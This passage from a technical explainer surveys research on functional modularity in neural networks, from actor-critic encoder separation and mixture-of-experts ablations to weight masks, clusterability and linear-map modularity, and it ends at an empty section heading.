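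Garcin and colleagues define the best representation as the smallest one that allows the lowest possible error. Their claim that no shared representation can be best for both the actor and the critic depends on this definition. A shared encoder that distinguished all four situations would let both perform perfectly, and it fails the definition only because each needs just two states. The conflict affects performance if the encoder lacks the capacity for both kinds of information, or if the extra information leads the policy to overfit.

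### What separation changed in Procgen

Garcin and colleagues trained agents on 200 levels of each Procgen game, then estimated the four measures from recorded play. The table shows how results with separate encoders differed from those with a shared encoder under PPO, a widely used training method.

| Information about | Actor | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Training level | −20% | +35% |
| Value | +37% | +41% |
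| Action taken | +23% | −48% |
| Next representation | −96% | +324% |

Three rows match the assembly line. The actor's representation lost nearly all its information about the next representation, while the critic's gained a great deal. The actor's representation came to carry more information about the action, and the critic's much less. No one specified which information either encoder should keep, so the different training objectives produced this specialisation once the encoders had separate weights.

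Value does not fit the pattern. Information about it rose almost as much in the actor as in the critic, although the assembly line suggests that an actor has little use for it. A probe for value would find it in both networks of the separated agent.

Some of the measured changes may come from the training schedule rather than the separation. The shared version trained both actor and critic on each batch of experience three times, while the separated version trained the actor once and the critic nine times. A comparison with equal numbers of passes would show how much of the specialisation comes from separation alone. The schedule may also help explain why the separated version scored higher than the shared one without the additions that Raileanu and Fergus had thought necessary.

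Having more weights is a less likely explanation for the better scores. Two encoders have about twice as many weights as one, but the separated agent still outperformed a shared agent with four times its number of weights.

### How the critic affects what the actor sees

Garcin and colleagues considered two ways value information could have risen in an actor that shared no weights with the critic and never had to predict value. The actor might have become better at extracting value information from the screen, or the screens might have contained more of it because the agent was visiting different situations.

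To distinguish between these explanations, they divided the value information in the actor's representation by the value information in the screens it received. The actor extracted 89.3% of the available value information with a shared encoder and 90.1% with separate ones, a difference well within the margin of error. But the screens contained more value information after separation. This supports the second explanation.

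The critic can influence the data the agent collects because its estimates determine which moves training reinforces. Suppose the coin game's critic overestimates the value of squares near a blue wall. A step towards the wall then produces a positive temporal-difference error, so the actor makes that step more often, and later training data contain more blue walls. In the experiments, when the researchers gave the critic an extra objective that arranged its representations by differences in value, the screens the agent collected became more informative about value in most cases. An objective that trained the critic to predict the effects of actions usually made the screens more informative about actions.

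The same calculation gives a picture of how much the two parts of a separated PPO agent overlap.

| Share of the available information extracted | Actor | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 90% | 94% |
| Training level | 52% | 88% |
| Action taken | 100% | 86% |

The actor and the critic extract clearly different amounts of information about the level, but almost the same amount about value. The other figures are less certain. The method sometimes underestimates how much information the screens contain, so Garcin and colleagues capped each share at 100%, which can hide differences between representations close to the cap. The cap may be why the critic still appears to extract 86% of the information about actions, although its total had fallen by almost half compared with the shared encoder. It also slightly weakens the evidence against the first explanation, since a share that starts at 89%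 has limited room to rise.

Replacing the critic therefore also changes the actor's training data, even if the two networks share no weights. During training, the two parts are much less independent than they look in a diagram of two unconnected networks. The effects of changing both do not simply add up. In PPO, training the actor to predict advantages made little difference by itself, and giving the critic the extra value objective made performance worse, but making both changes together improved performance sharply. Garcin and colleagues suggest that the actor's new objective cancelled the bias that the critic's objective had introduced into data collection.

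### When value information helps the actor

Phasic policy gradient periodically pauses ordinary training to teach the actor's encoder to predict value from a very large batch of past experience. It performed better than PPO in Garcin and colleagues' experiments, which suggests that value information does not always cause overfitting when it reaches the actor.

They resolve the apparent contradiction by splitting value information into two parts:

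$$I(Z;V) = I(Z;V \mid L) + \big[\,I(Z;L) - I(Z;L \mid V)\,\big]$$

The first term is the information the representation carries about value within a given level. In the coin game, for example, three coins within reach are a good sign in any level. The bracket is the information it carries about value by identifying the level, such as that a blue background means a long one. Only the first kind should carry over to new levels. Large, varied batches favour that kind, and teaching value to the actor helped only with such batches. Since an actor can gain from information about value, the best division of an agent may include such information in the part that chooses actions.

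The specialisation was also weaker in agents trained with phasic policy gradient. Their separated actor extracted 76% of the available information about the level and their critic 82%, compared with 52% and 88% under PPO. The same architecture can therefore produce more or less specialised parts, depending on what the designers train each part to do.

### Does a shared network contain the same units?

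Garcin and colleagues present specialised information as an alternative explanation that does not exclude interference. Interference alone would explain why separation improves performance even if the actor and the critic needed identical information, but it would not by itself predict that their representations should diverge in the way the assembly line suggests. Finding that they diverge, however, does not show that the divergence caused the better scores. The shared agent did not catch up even with four times as many weights, which is evidence against a simple lack of capacity, but a bigger encoder could still suffer from conflicting updates or learn to recognise levels by their backgrounds.

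Neither experiment shows how an unseparated network organises the same work. A shared encoder for the assembly line could represent the number of parts left along one direction and whether the current part is defective along another. Value and action would then depend on separate subspaces, even though the designers had not separated them. The encoder could also represent the four situations without such directions. Either network could score worse than a separated one on new levels, so a lower score would not show whether the network had separated value and action internally.

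Ablating parts of the shared encoder could distinguish these cases, but the mutual-information measures would not, because both representations identify all four situations and so contain the same information.

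## Whether separate wiring produces separate function

Garcin and colleagues' separated actors and critics came to carry different information, but they differed in training objectives as well as weights. To find out what wiring does by itself, an experimenter needs two parts that share a task, with an adjustable number of connections between them. Béna and Goodman (2025) built a small network of this kind in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*.

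### A task that needs one shared bit

The network has two recurrent modules, each with 25 fully interconnected neurons. Each module receives a picture of one handwritten digit. The network must output the first digit if both are even or both are odd, and the second digit otherwise. The right answer is 4 for the pair 4 and 8, and 7 for the pair 4 and 7.

An engineer would divide this work by having each module recognise its own digit and send the other a single bit, for odd or even. To see whether training finds that division, Béna and Goodman varied *p*, the fraction of the 625 possible connections in each direction that the modules could use. They measured structural modularity with *Q*, a standard score that compares the number of connections inside modules with the number expected if the connections were shuffled. For two equal modules,

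$$Q = \frac{1-p}{2(1+p)}$$

*Q* is 0 when every neuron connects to every other, and 0.5 when the modules have no connections between them.

The researchers measured specialisation in three ways after freezing the trained network. They trained a probe to classify each digit from one module's activity. They trained a new output layer to classify the digits from both modules, then silenced one module and recorded the loss. They also held one digit fixed while changing the other, and measured how similar a module's activity stayed.

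Each measure gives a raw score for a module and a digit, which the researchers rescale so that chance becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1. Suppose a probe on the first module identifies the first digit 91% of the time and the second digit 28% of the time. With ten digits, chance is 10%, so the rescaled scores are 0.9 and 0.2, and the difference is 0.7. If the second module shows the reverse pattern, the network's specialisation is 0.7. If probes on both modules identify both digits equally well, it is 0.

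The ablation measure records how much performance a newly trained output layer loses. It can therefore show where a digit's identity is available in the network, but not what the network's own answer depends on.

### How few connections the modules needed

Specialisation stayed weak on all three measures even when *Q* exceeded 0.4, and rose sharply only as *Q* approached its maximum. The exact thresholds come from an earlier version of the study, Béna and Goodman's *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (2021), which used modules of 100 neurons and some different measures. One of those measures counts how many of the 5% of weights that best identify a digit are in each module. The connection counts below follow from the formula.

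| Connections used, out of 10,000 each way | *Q* | Specialisation |
|---|---|---|
| about 1,800 | 0.35 | little or none on any measure |
| about 1,100 | 0.40 | starts to rise substantially on the weight measure |
| about 100 | 0.49 | starts to rise on the other two measures |

A wiring diagram of the network with 1,800 connections would show two clear clusters, but both modules would carry information about both digits. The task needs only one bit to cross between them, but nothing in training limits the exchange to one bit when more connections are available. In the 2025 experiments, accuracy also rose with the number of connections, so the most specialised networks were not the most accurate.

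The networks are tiny, the task is artificial, and *Q* may not be the best measure of structure. The direction of the result still matters, because Béna and Goodman chose a task that suits specialisation. If two modules that receive different inputs and need to exchange almost no information become functionally entangled, separate wiring alone is poor evidence of separate function in a larger system.

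### Separable inputs and scarce neurons

Some experiments changed the task instead of the wiring. When Béna and Goodman made the two digits match more often, specialisation fell, because recognising one digit then gave a module a good deal of information about the other. When they gave each module letters from a different set, specialisation increased, because skill at reading one set helps less with the other, making it harder for a module to learn both.

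Limited resources had a similar effect. The number of connections between the modules mattered most when each module received only its own digit. When both modules received both digits, limiting the connections could not keep information apart, so the size of the modules mattered instead. They began to divide the work when each was too small to recognise both digits. Forcing their output through a layer of five neurons also increased specialisation, perhaps because the modules then had to do work that the output layer would otherwise have done.

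In one arrangement, each module had its own output and the more confident module's answer counted. One module often ended up making most of the decisions while the other supplied it with context. This is poor specialisation by the digit measures, because the deciding module has information about both digits, but Béna and Goodman point out that deciding and informing could also count as a division of labour. Measures designed to detect one division of labour can therefore miss another.

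Specialisation also changed within a single run. In networks with many connections, it collapsed as soon as the modules began to communicate, and with noisy pictures it kept falling at later steps. If one digit appeared before the other, both modules started to represent it, and the second module switched to its own digit only when that digit appeared. An experimenter who ablates a module at the first step could therefore identify a functional unit that no longer exists by the fourth step.

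*Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization* similarly reports that training on the task alone did not separate functions. Its networks had two groups of neurons and had to remember two independent things. The groups differentiated only when training also penalised the information they shared. Without the penalty, neurons responded to mixtures of both memories.

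### When training must also choose the module

Béna and Goodman fixed which module received which digit, but many modular networks have to learn which module should handle which input. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, tested how well such networks learn this, using artificial data for which the right assignment was known.

Each example contains some inputs and a label for the rule to apply. With inputs 1 and 2, for instance, one rule might add them to give 3 and another multiply them to give 2. In the modular networks, every module *m* produces an answer $y_m$, and the output is a weighted sum:

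$$y = \sum_m p_m\, y_m$$

The weights $p_m$ add up to 1. With as many modules as rules, perfect specialisation means that each rule gives all the weight to a different module. The researchers trained about 20,000 networks of four kinds:

- one large network without modules;
- a modular network that chose its weights from the inputs and the rule label;
- a modular network that chose them from the rule label alone;
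- a modular network whose weights the researchers set correctly in advance.

The networks with preset weights performed best in most comparisons, especially when there were many rules. The ordinary modular networks usually did better than the single large network, but often only by a small margin. Training did not produce the specialised solution, even though the same modules could implement it. Giving the weighting step only the rule label helped only slightly.

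One symptom was *collapse*, in which some modules do almost nothing while others handle several rules. Mittal and colleagues scored collapse by the least-used module, as $1 - R \min_m p(m)$, where *R* is the number of modules and *p*(*m*) is module *m*'s average share of the weight. With four modules, the score is 0 if all have equal shares and 0.8 if the least-used module has a 5% share. Collapse worsened as the number of rules grew from 2 to 32.

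However, a low collapse score is not evidence of specialisation, because choosing modules at random also uses them all equally without giving any of them a distinct function. The experiments used simple rules, unlimited data and generic training settings, so better training might close some of the gap. They remain useful because they allow comparison with a known correct division, which nobody has for a language model.

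### How a mixture of experts routes a token

Large language models now use the same idea at scale, as mixtures of experts. In each layer that has experts, a small *router* turns a token's hidden state *x* into a probability $p_i$ for every expert *i*, picks the *k* most probable, and adds up their weighted outputs:

$$y = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{top } k} p_i\, E_i(x)$$

A layer may also have shared experts, which process every token. To prevent collapse, engineers usually add a *load-balancing* penalty that grows when a few experts receive most of the tokens. The penalty encourages even use, but experts can be used evenly without specialising, as the random-choice comparison shows.

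The router's choices are easy to record, but they show only which experts processed the text. Even if the router sends most Spanish text to the same few experts, those experts may not be a Spanish module. Other experts might have processed the text just as well, or the same experts might matter just as much for French.

### Six families in Command A+

In *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026) tested such groups by ablation. They used Cohere's Command A+, a model that has 218 billion weights, with 25 billion active for any one token. It uses eight of its 128 experts for each token, plus one shared expert.

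The researchers ran labelled text through the model and recorded the routing. For each of six subjects (mathematics, code, general reasoning, Arabic, Chinese and Spanish), they selected a family of the 16 experts with the highest *lift*, meaning those used most disproportionately for that subject's text. They *pre-registered* the families and their predictions, fixing both before any ablation. Then they blocked one family at a time, so that the router had to choose its eight experts from the rest.

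A family counted as a module if it met two conditions. First, blocking it had to harm performance on its own subject by more than two standard deviations above the average harm from blocking 16 random experts, calculated from about ten random draws. Second, blocking it could harm no other subject more than a third as much as its own. Together, these conditions set a numerical threshold for one half of a double dissociation in each family.

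The harm is the average increase in the model's negative log probability for the correct next token. The table shows it on Wikipedia articles for the languages and on correct solutions for the skills.

| Family | Harm to own subject | Bar from random experts | Worst harm elsewhere | A third of own harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.43 (English) | 0.60 |
| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.43 (Arabic) | 0.43 |
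| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.37 (English) | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.08 (general) | 0.12 |
| Code | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.17 (mathematics) | 0.16 |
| General reasoning | 0.10 | 0.19 | not applicable | 0.03 |

Arabic clearly passes, with a 95% interval for its harm of 1.73 to 1.86. The harm is severe, as the ablation raised the model's uncertainty from the equivalent of choosing among about 8 equally likely tokens to about 49. The comparison covers only other languages, so the Arabic experts may still matter for mathematics or code.

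Five of the six families mattered more to their subject than random experts did. These five, identified by routing, therefore had a causal role in their subject, but most of the six families also had effects outside their subject.

### How the measurement changed the verdict

Under the original rule, three of the six families are modules: Arabic, Spanish and mathematics. But Spanish passes by only 0.002 and code fails by only 0.009, so Salomone and colleagues added a stricter rule. It requires the upper end of the interval for the worst harm elsewhere to be below a third of the lower end of the interval for the family's own harm. For mathematics, that lower end is 0.33, which sets the limit at 0.11, and the interval around its worst harm elsewhere, 0.08, extends above the limit. Only Arabic passes the stricter rule.

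The result also depended on the choice of text. Ablating the Spanish family of experts looked selective on a standard set of translated passages, but on Wikipedia articles it damaged Arabic up to the limit. The Spanish and Arabic families share only two experts, and the researchers did not test whether those two explain the damage.

The choice of score also affected the result. Blocking the mathematics family lowered the model's score by 16 percentage points on a set of competition problems and by 11 on a test of general reasoning. The second drop is far too large if the family is a separate module for mathematics. But the harm to general reasoning was small when measured by the probability of correct solutions. A plausible explanation is that the two subjects share reasoning steps that the model needs to work out an answer, while scoring an answer already written requires much less of that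 reasoning.

For code, the two scores conflicted in the opposite direction. Blocking the family of code experts did not change the share of programming problems that the model solved, but it made the text of those problems much harder to predict (a rise of 1.29), and mathematics text too (a rise of 0.62). A study that used only the share of problems solved could have concluded that the code experts did nothing, while one that used only text prediction could have concluded that they were important and also involved in mathematics.

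Some of these comparisons rest on little data. The 16-point loss in mathematics is 4 problems out of 25, the programming test had 60 problems, and the researchers ran each accuracy test once. They checked their method on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model in which earlier work had reported separate language and task experts, and found the same pattern. But the figures they report for this check measure overlap between the most-used experts, so the check supports the routing analysis more than the ablation rule. They did not run a negative control on a model known to lack modules, so the study does not show how often the method finds modules by mistake. The main results also come from a single model.

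Compression is an unlikely explanation. The first tests used a version of Command A+ with most of its expert weights stored in 4 bits, but Arabic was again the only family to pass the stricter rule on the uncompressed model, with a harm of 1.81. Spanish went from barely passing the looser rule to barely failing it.

Salomone and colleagues suggest that Arabic separates because it has its own script and vocabulary, while mathematics and code draw on shared computation. This explanation fits Béna and Goodman's finding about separable inputs, but Chinese also has its own script, and it fell far short of separating. Salomone and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot explain why Arabic is different.

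Families of 16 may also be the wrong size to test. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) examined single experts in OLMoE, a much smaller model. The researchers generated a description of each expert's job from its activity, wrote prompts to match the description, and measured how much the expert contributed to the predicted word. The expert was usually among the top eight contributors in its layer. In 80% of cases, the router did not select it on prompts written for other experts.

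That last figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because OLMoE uses only 8 of its 64 experts per layer for each token, so a random expert would be inactive about 87% of the time. The stronger evidence is that the router consistently selected the expert for its own prompts. The experts may well have narrow functions, such as completing one kind of phrase, without forming a unit for a whole subject. Measuring an expert's contribution also doesn't show what would happen without it, as an ablation would.

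### Documents as hints about which experts belong together

Designers can try to change the training if ordinary training rarely produces units for whole subjects. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) added one constraint, which relies on a document usually staying on one topic. During training, the router averages its probabilities over all the tokens in a document and puts the experts with the highest averages in a pool. It must then choose each token's eight experts from that pool.

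A medical article might get a pool of 32 experts and a football report a partly overlapping pool of 32, without anyone labelling the topics. The pool size varies at random between documents, because a model trained with one fixed size worked poorly at others. Wang and colleagues also had to balance the load over many documents, because balancing it over only a few pushed each document's tokens towards many experts, which conflicted with keeping each document within its pool.

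Researchers trained EMO and an ordinary model with the same 128-expert design on the same trillion tokens. For each subject in two large multiple-choice tests, they kept only the most relevant experts, which they could identify from a handful of examples.

| Experts kept | Accuracy lost by the ordinary model | Accuracy lost by EMO |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | about 10 points | about 1 point |
| 12.5% | about 15 points | about 3 points |

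A more sophisticated way of choosing experts did not restore the ordinary model's accuracy, which suggests that the difference lies in what the experts learned. When the experts to keep were chosen at random, accuracy quickly fell towards the level of guessing. The full EMO model performed about as well as the ordinary one overall, though it scored slightly lower on four of the five groups of tests.

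In EMO, groups of tokens with similar routing corresponded to topics such as health or American politics, especially in later layers, rather than to prepositions, proper names or definite articles as in the ordinary model. An ordinary model can therefore have specialised experts and still need nearly all of them to answer a question about biology, since biology texts contain every kind of word.

These results show that a small set of experts is sufficient for a subject. A functional unit must also be selective, so removing the biology experts should damage performance on biology but not history. Wang and colleagues propose switching off groups of experts, such as those for gambling or adult content in a children's product, but they present this as a future use. Their pruning results don't settle whether the experts are selective, because enough biology knowledge might be stored in two places,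 or the biology experts might also be needed for history.

In a preliminary experiment on replaceability, the researchers trained a set of 32 experts further on its own, then put it back into the full model. The full model improved but did not perform as well as the set had alone, so the retrained experts did not fit perfectly back into the model.

### Assigning the jobs in advance

A more direct approach assigns each expert a function from the start. In *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025) made four copies of every layer in language models with about a billion weights. They intended the copies for language, logic, social reasoning and world knowledge, to match four networks in the human brain. A router sends each token to one copy in each layer.

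The researchers began with 3,055 worked answers to reasoning questions. OpenAI's GPT-4o assigned each sentence to one of the four domains, and each copy trained on the sentences for its domain. Next, the researchers froze the copies and trained the router. Finally, they trained the whole model on 939,000 ordinary examples without domain labels. This last stage was by far the largest and could have erased the division, but the routing largely preserved it.

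Removing the logic expert sharply lowered scores on two mathematics tests, while removing the social expert slightly raised them. In the model based on Meta's Llama, removing the least relevant expert raised the score on grade-school mathematics problems from 34.7% to 39.0%. The contrast between experts provides evidence about selectivity that EMO's pruning does not.

Other ablations had less specific effects. Removing the language expert reduced scores on most tests to roughly chance, because the early layers send nearly every token through it. Removing the world expert also lowered performance on a group of social tasks. The 2026 version of *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, which includes a model with 3 billion weights, likewise found that some groups of tasks depend on distinct experts and others on several.

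To isolate the role of the labels, AlKhamissi and colleagues trained another model with the same wiring and three stages, but assigned the sentences to experts at random. With Llama as the base, this model's average score was 33.6%, compared with 36.3% for the specialised model and 35.8% for a model without experts. With a different base model, the scores were 37.6%, 38.7% and 37.7% respectively. The gains from specialisation were small, but the wiring alone produced no gain with either base model.

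### When a built boundary becomes a functional one

Suppose the encoder in the coin game were split into two halves of 128 numbers, one for the policy head and one for the value head, with signals passing freely between them. Béna and Goodman's results suggest that both halves would represent much the same things. They would still overlap if the connections were cut, because a nearby hole matters both for choosing a move and for forecasting reward. Only information useful to one head and not the other, such as how much of the level remains, would tend to end up in just one half.

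The two halves would at least receive different training signals, since errors in the forecast would adjust one half and errors in the moves would adjust the other. Those signals could push the halves to specialise, as labelled sentences do in AlKhamissi and colleagues' work and document boundaries do in EMO. This is a likely reason separate actors and critics specialise, while modules with a common objective often don't.

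Perception has no such signal in the coin game. Training scores the encoder only on how useful its numbers are to the two heads, not on whether it recognises a hole. Even with its own wiring, the encoder can therefore take over part of the valuing and choosing, and a large one probably would. To limit it to perception, the designers would have to give it its own objective, such as predicting the next screen, and stop both heads' errors from adjusting its weights.

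## Modules in small networks trained without them

Most networks have no designed boundary between value and action, or between any other two functions. If training has created one, researchers have to search for it, and what they find depends on whether they look at neurons, individual weights or directions in a representation.

### Clustering the graph of weights

The simplest search ignores what the network does and looks only at its wiring. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, treated a trained network as a graph. Each neuron is a node, and the line between two neurons in adjacent layers is as strong as the absolute value of their weight. They then divided the neurons into 12 clusters, trying to cut as little connection strength as possible. Their score for a division is the *normalised cut*, or n-cut:

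$$\text{n-cut} = \sum_i \frac{W(X_i, \bar X_i)}{\text{vol}(X_i)}$$

The numerator is the total strength of the lines leaving cluster $X_i$. The denominator, the cluster's volume, adds up the strengths of the lines at each of its neurons, so it counts internal lines twice. A cluster whose internal lines have a total strength of 8 and whose outgoing lines have a total strength of 4 has a volume of 20 and contributes 4/20, or 0.2, to the n-cut. Dividing the n-cut by the number of clusters gives the average share of connection strength that leaves a cluster.

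Checking every possible division would take far too long, so Filan and colleagues used *spectral clustering*, which approximates the best division. It uses the graph to calculate coordinates for each neuron that place strongly connected neurons close together, then groups nearby neurons.

Any network with uneven weights can be divided in some way that looks fairly good, so the researchers compared each network with 50 copies whose weights they had shuffled within each layer. Image classifiers with four hidden layers usually had a lower n-cut than every shuffled copy if training included pruning (which removed 90% of the weights) or dropout (which switches off random neurons during training). Large classifiers trained on the ImageNet photograph collection also had a lower n-cut than nearly all their shuffled copies. Pruned small convolutional networks did not. The networks with four hidden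 layers no longer had unusually low n-cuts when the researchers divided them into two clusters instead of 12.

The difference is reliable but not large. In one test with ten clusters, digit classifiers trained with dropout and pruning had an average n-cut of 6.69, compared with 7.42 for their shuffled copies. This means that about 67% of connection strength left the clusters in the trained networks, compared with about 74% in the shuffled ones. With that much connection strength crossing cluster boundaries, the trained networks are far from nearly decomposable in Simon's sense.

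Filan and colleagues suspected that clusters form when parts of a network compute different things independently. They tested this with pictures of two digits side by side. In one version, the digits matched and the network named them. In the other, the digits were unrelated and the network gave the last digit of their sum, so it could usefully process each half separately before combining the results. Networks trained on the sums were more clusterable relative to their shuffles than networks trained on matching digits, but their n-cuts were no lower, so the result supports the hypothesis only weakly.

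Weights also cannot show what a cluster does. An earlier version, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), used "modularity" and "clusterability" for the same score, whereas the 2021 paper says only that clusterability gives hope that networks are in some sense modular. A follow-up, *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), tested what clusters do by ablating the neurons in each one and comparing the effects with those of ablating random groups.

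### Masks over individual weights

Two computations can pass through the same neuron while using different weights, much as two signals can share a wire. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, therefore searched for sets of weights instead of groups of neurons. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a network on the whole task and freeze its weights.
2. Give every weight an on/off switch, with a trainable probability of being on that starts at 0.9.
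3. Train only these probabilities on one part of the task, with a penalty for leaving switches on.
4. Keep the weights whose probability ends above 0.5.

The result is a *mask*, which keeps the weights that one part of the task needs. Inverting the mask removes those weights and keeps the rest, so it works as an ablation. The switches have to be fully on or off, because intermediate values could rescale the weights and change what the network computes.

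In one experiment, researchers trained a network to add or multiply two numbers and give the last two digits of the answer. Both operations used the same input and output neurons. The masks marking the weights each operation needed overlapped most in the input and output layers and less in the layers between. Multiplication needed 3.8 times as many weights as addition. When the researchers kept only the addition weights of an ordinary feed-forward network and gave it multiplication problems, it tended to add the numbers instead. Training had partly separated the two operations into different weights, although nothing in the design required it.

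Another experiment tested whether networks reuse a part when they need the same operation twice. The network received four numbers and had to output *a* + *b* and *c* + *d*, using different input and output neurons for each sum. The table shows the accuracy of a recurrent network.

| Weights kept | *a* + *b* | *c* + *d* |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% |
| Those needed for *a* + *b* | 100% | 1% |
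| All except those needed for *a* + *b* | 2% | 100% |
| Those needed for *c* + *d* | 1% | 100% |
| All except those needed for *c* + *d* | 99% | 2% |

Guessing would give 1%, so this is an almost perfect double dissociation. But both tasks are addition, and the network had learned to add twice. It did the same when it received one pair at a time, so the duplication wasn't caused by having to compute both sums at once. Csordás and colleagues conclude that ordinary networks specialise but tend not to reuse what they have learned, and that sharing depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on how similar the operations are.

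An agent that sees holes through two cameras might learn two separate hole detectors. Each could pass an ablation test, but the usual agent diagram, with its single perception box, would still be wrong. A double dissociation shows that two jobs depend on different weights, but not whether the jobs differ in kind.

### Pruning down to a subroutine

A network that keeps two tasks separate might still not break a single task into steps. To test for such steps, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) trained networks in *Break It Down* to pick the odd one out of four images. In one version, three images showed a shape that was both inside another shape and touching it, and the fourth broke this rule. A network could solve this by checking "inside" and "touching" separately and combining the answers, or by learning a single template for a shape that is inside and touching another.

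The researchers froze each trained network and searched for the smallest set of weights that could check "inside" while ignoring "touching". They then tested this subnetwork on puzzles where the odd image failed only on "inside" and on puzzles where it failed only on "touching". If the network had separate checks, the subnetwork should do well on the "inside" puzzles and badly on the "touching" ones, and deleting it should leave the full network bad at "inside" and good at "touching". If the network had only a template, performance should suffer equally on both kinds of puzzle.

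Both the image networks and a small language model that had to spot ungrammatical sentences tended to use separate checks, though the results varied. In an image network that had to combine "touching" with the number of shapes, the check for touching occupied a small, removable subnetwork, while the check for number was more spread out. Pretraining on ordinary text made the separation more consistent in language, but similar pretraining did not help in vision.

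Lepori and colleagues also ran the search on networks with random weights. In three cases, including the diffuse check for number, the pattern in the trained networks did not differ significantly from that in the random ones. The search can find a subroutine in a random network, which has learned none, because choosing which weights to keep is a kind of training. A network with 20 weights has 2²⁰ possible masks, or about a million, and some of them may leave a network that does a job the full one never did. The ablation half of the test is less prone to this problem when the full network already performs the task, because it measures damage to an ability that training produced.

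Lepori and colleagues acknowledge that the researcher also has to name the subroutines in advance. If a network divides its work in some other way, a researcher who looks for "inside" and "touching" can miss the division or describe it inaccurately.

### Agents with a penalty on long connections

None of these networks was an agent. Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, studied reinforcement-learning agents in small grid games, and changed the training to encourage modules. They gave each neuron in the actor a position, with one row per layer, and added a penalty for strong and long connections:

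$$L = \lambda \sum_{i,j} \log\big((d_{ij} - 0.95)\,|w_{ij}| + 1\big)$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the weight between neurons *i* and *j*, $d_{ij}$ is the distance between them, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The distance ranges from 1, for neurons directly opposite each other, to about 1.41, for neurons at opposite ends of adjacent rows. A weight of 1 adds about 0.05λ to the penalty at the shortest distance and about 0.38λ at the longest. The training program also swapped neurons within a row when that lowered the penalty, so an important connection could become shorter instead of disappearing. After pruning the weakest connections, the program trained the agent further without the penalty.

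In one game, the agent had to reach the correct key out of two. In the others, one of which was three-dimensional, it had to reach a goal while avoiding moving obstacles. As λ increased, the actor split into one module for each axis of movement. Each module received mainly the coordinates along its axis and controlled the moves along it.

A program could find these modules without a person inspecting the network. It first clustered the neurons by their weights. It then merged neighbouring clusters when this made them more isolated or brought them closer to a second clustering, which grouped neurons whose activities rose and fell together. The researchers tested the modules by changing their weights and watching 10,000 games. The table shows the result for one agent in the key game.

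| Change | Moves up or down | Moves left or right | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 49% | 94% |
| Disable the up/down module | 2% | 98% | 35% |
| Disable the left/right module | 97% | 3% | 39% |

This looks like a clean double dissociation, with two qualifications. The agent has to move somewhere, so when one kind of move becomes rarer, the other must become more common. The researchers also disabled a module by setting all its parameters to −50, which could suppress the moves it controls regardless of what it had computed before.

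Reversing the signs of a module's parameters is more informative. With the up/down module reversed, 99% of the agent's moves were up or down, but only about 1 in 10,000 of them reached the right key, compared with 43 in 100 before. We should expect this if the module chooses the direction along its axis and the reversal sends the agent the wrong way.

Each module in the actor ran from input to output, so the actor resembled Brooks's layers more than a sense-plan-act design. Nothing like separate perception, reward and action modules appeared, but the experiment gave that division little chance to appear. The agents received coordinates instead of pictures, so they had almost nothing to perceive. The critic, a separate network with no penalty, estimated value, so the actor did not have to. The actor's closest equivalent to a goal was the input identifying the right key, and both modules used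 it at every penalty strength.

Without the penalty, the modules were far less isolated, and with a weak penalty they still shared inputs in the first layer. Under strong penalties in the obstacle games, the actors relied increasingly on the goal's position and less on the obstacles', so some of the separation came from discarding information. At the point where modules emerged, average success fell by 11.4% and 12.5% in the two obstacle games, but by only 0.8% in the key game. When the researchers removed distance from the penalty, strong penalties still produced isolated modules, probably because a network with very few connections has room only for separate paths.

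The penalty made the actor divide into modules, but the task determined where it divided. When Soligo and colleagues trained an agent in the same way to play Pong, in which the paddle moves along a single axis, they found one module. An actor trained without the penalty might also handle the two axes separately, in directions spread across many neurons, but clustering neurons cannot show whether it does.

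### Neurons, rotations and linear maps

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, designed a search for such directions. Let **h** be a network's representation of an input, a list of *D* numbers. The search looks for a matrix *Q* that rewrites the list in three blocks:

$$\mathbf z = Q\mathbf h = [\,\mathbf z_A,\ \mathbf z_B,\ \mathbf z_{\text{res}}\,] \qquad\qquad d_A + d_B + d_{\text{res}} = D$$

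The first block should contain what function A needs and the second what function B needs. The residual block holds everything else, so the search does not have to force all the network's information into two boxes. *Q* can come from three families, which correspond to three kinds of modularity:

- *Unit-level modularity*: *Q* only reorders the neurons, so each function must have neurons of its own.
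- *Orthogonal modularity*: *Q* can rotate the representation, so each function needs its own directions, at right angles to the other's.
- *Linear modularity*: *Q* can also stretch and skew the representation, within a limit, so the directions can meet at any angle that isn't too small.

The families of transformations are nested, since reordering is a special case of rotation and rotation is a special case of an invertible linear map. The most restrictive family that separates two functions shows how the network has arranged them.

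Rotated functions stay separable, as the value and move scores did in the earlier two-neuron example, but skewed ones may not. Suppose the coin game's encoder has two neurons with activities *v* + *m* and *v* + 2*m*, where *v* is the value estimate and *m* is a score for moving left. If *v* is 3 and *m* is 1, the activities are 4 and 5. The heads recover *v* as twice the first activity minus the second, and *m* as the second minus the first.

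The move score lies along the direction (1, 2), because adding 1 to *m* adds 1 to the first neuron and 2 to the second. Removing that direction by rotation leaves activities of 1.2 and −0.6. This ablation is selective, because the move score changes from 1 to −1.8 while the value head still gets 3. The rotation's only other direction is at right angles to the first. Removing it leaves activities of 2.8 and 5.6, which reduces the value estimate to 0 but also changes the move score to 2.8. A skewed map can remove *v* and leave activities of 1 and 2, which still give the correct move score. These two neurons therefore have linear modularity but not orthogonal modularity.

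### Scoring a double dissociation

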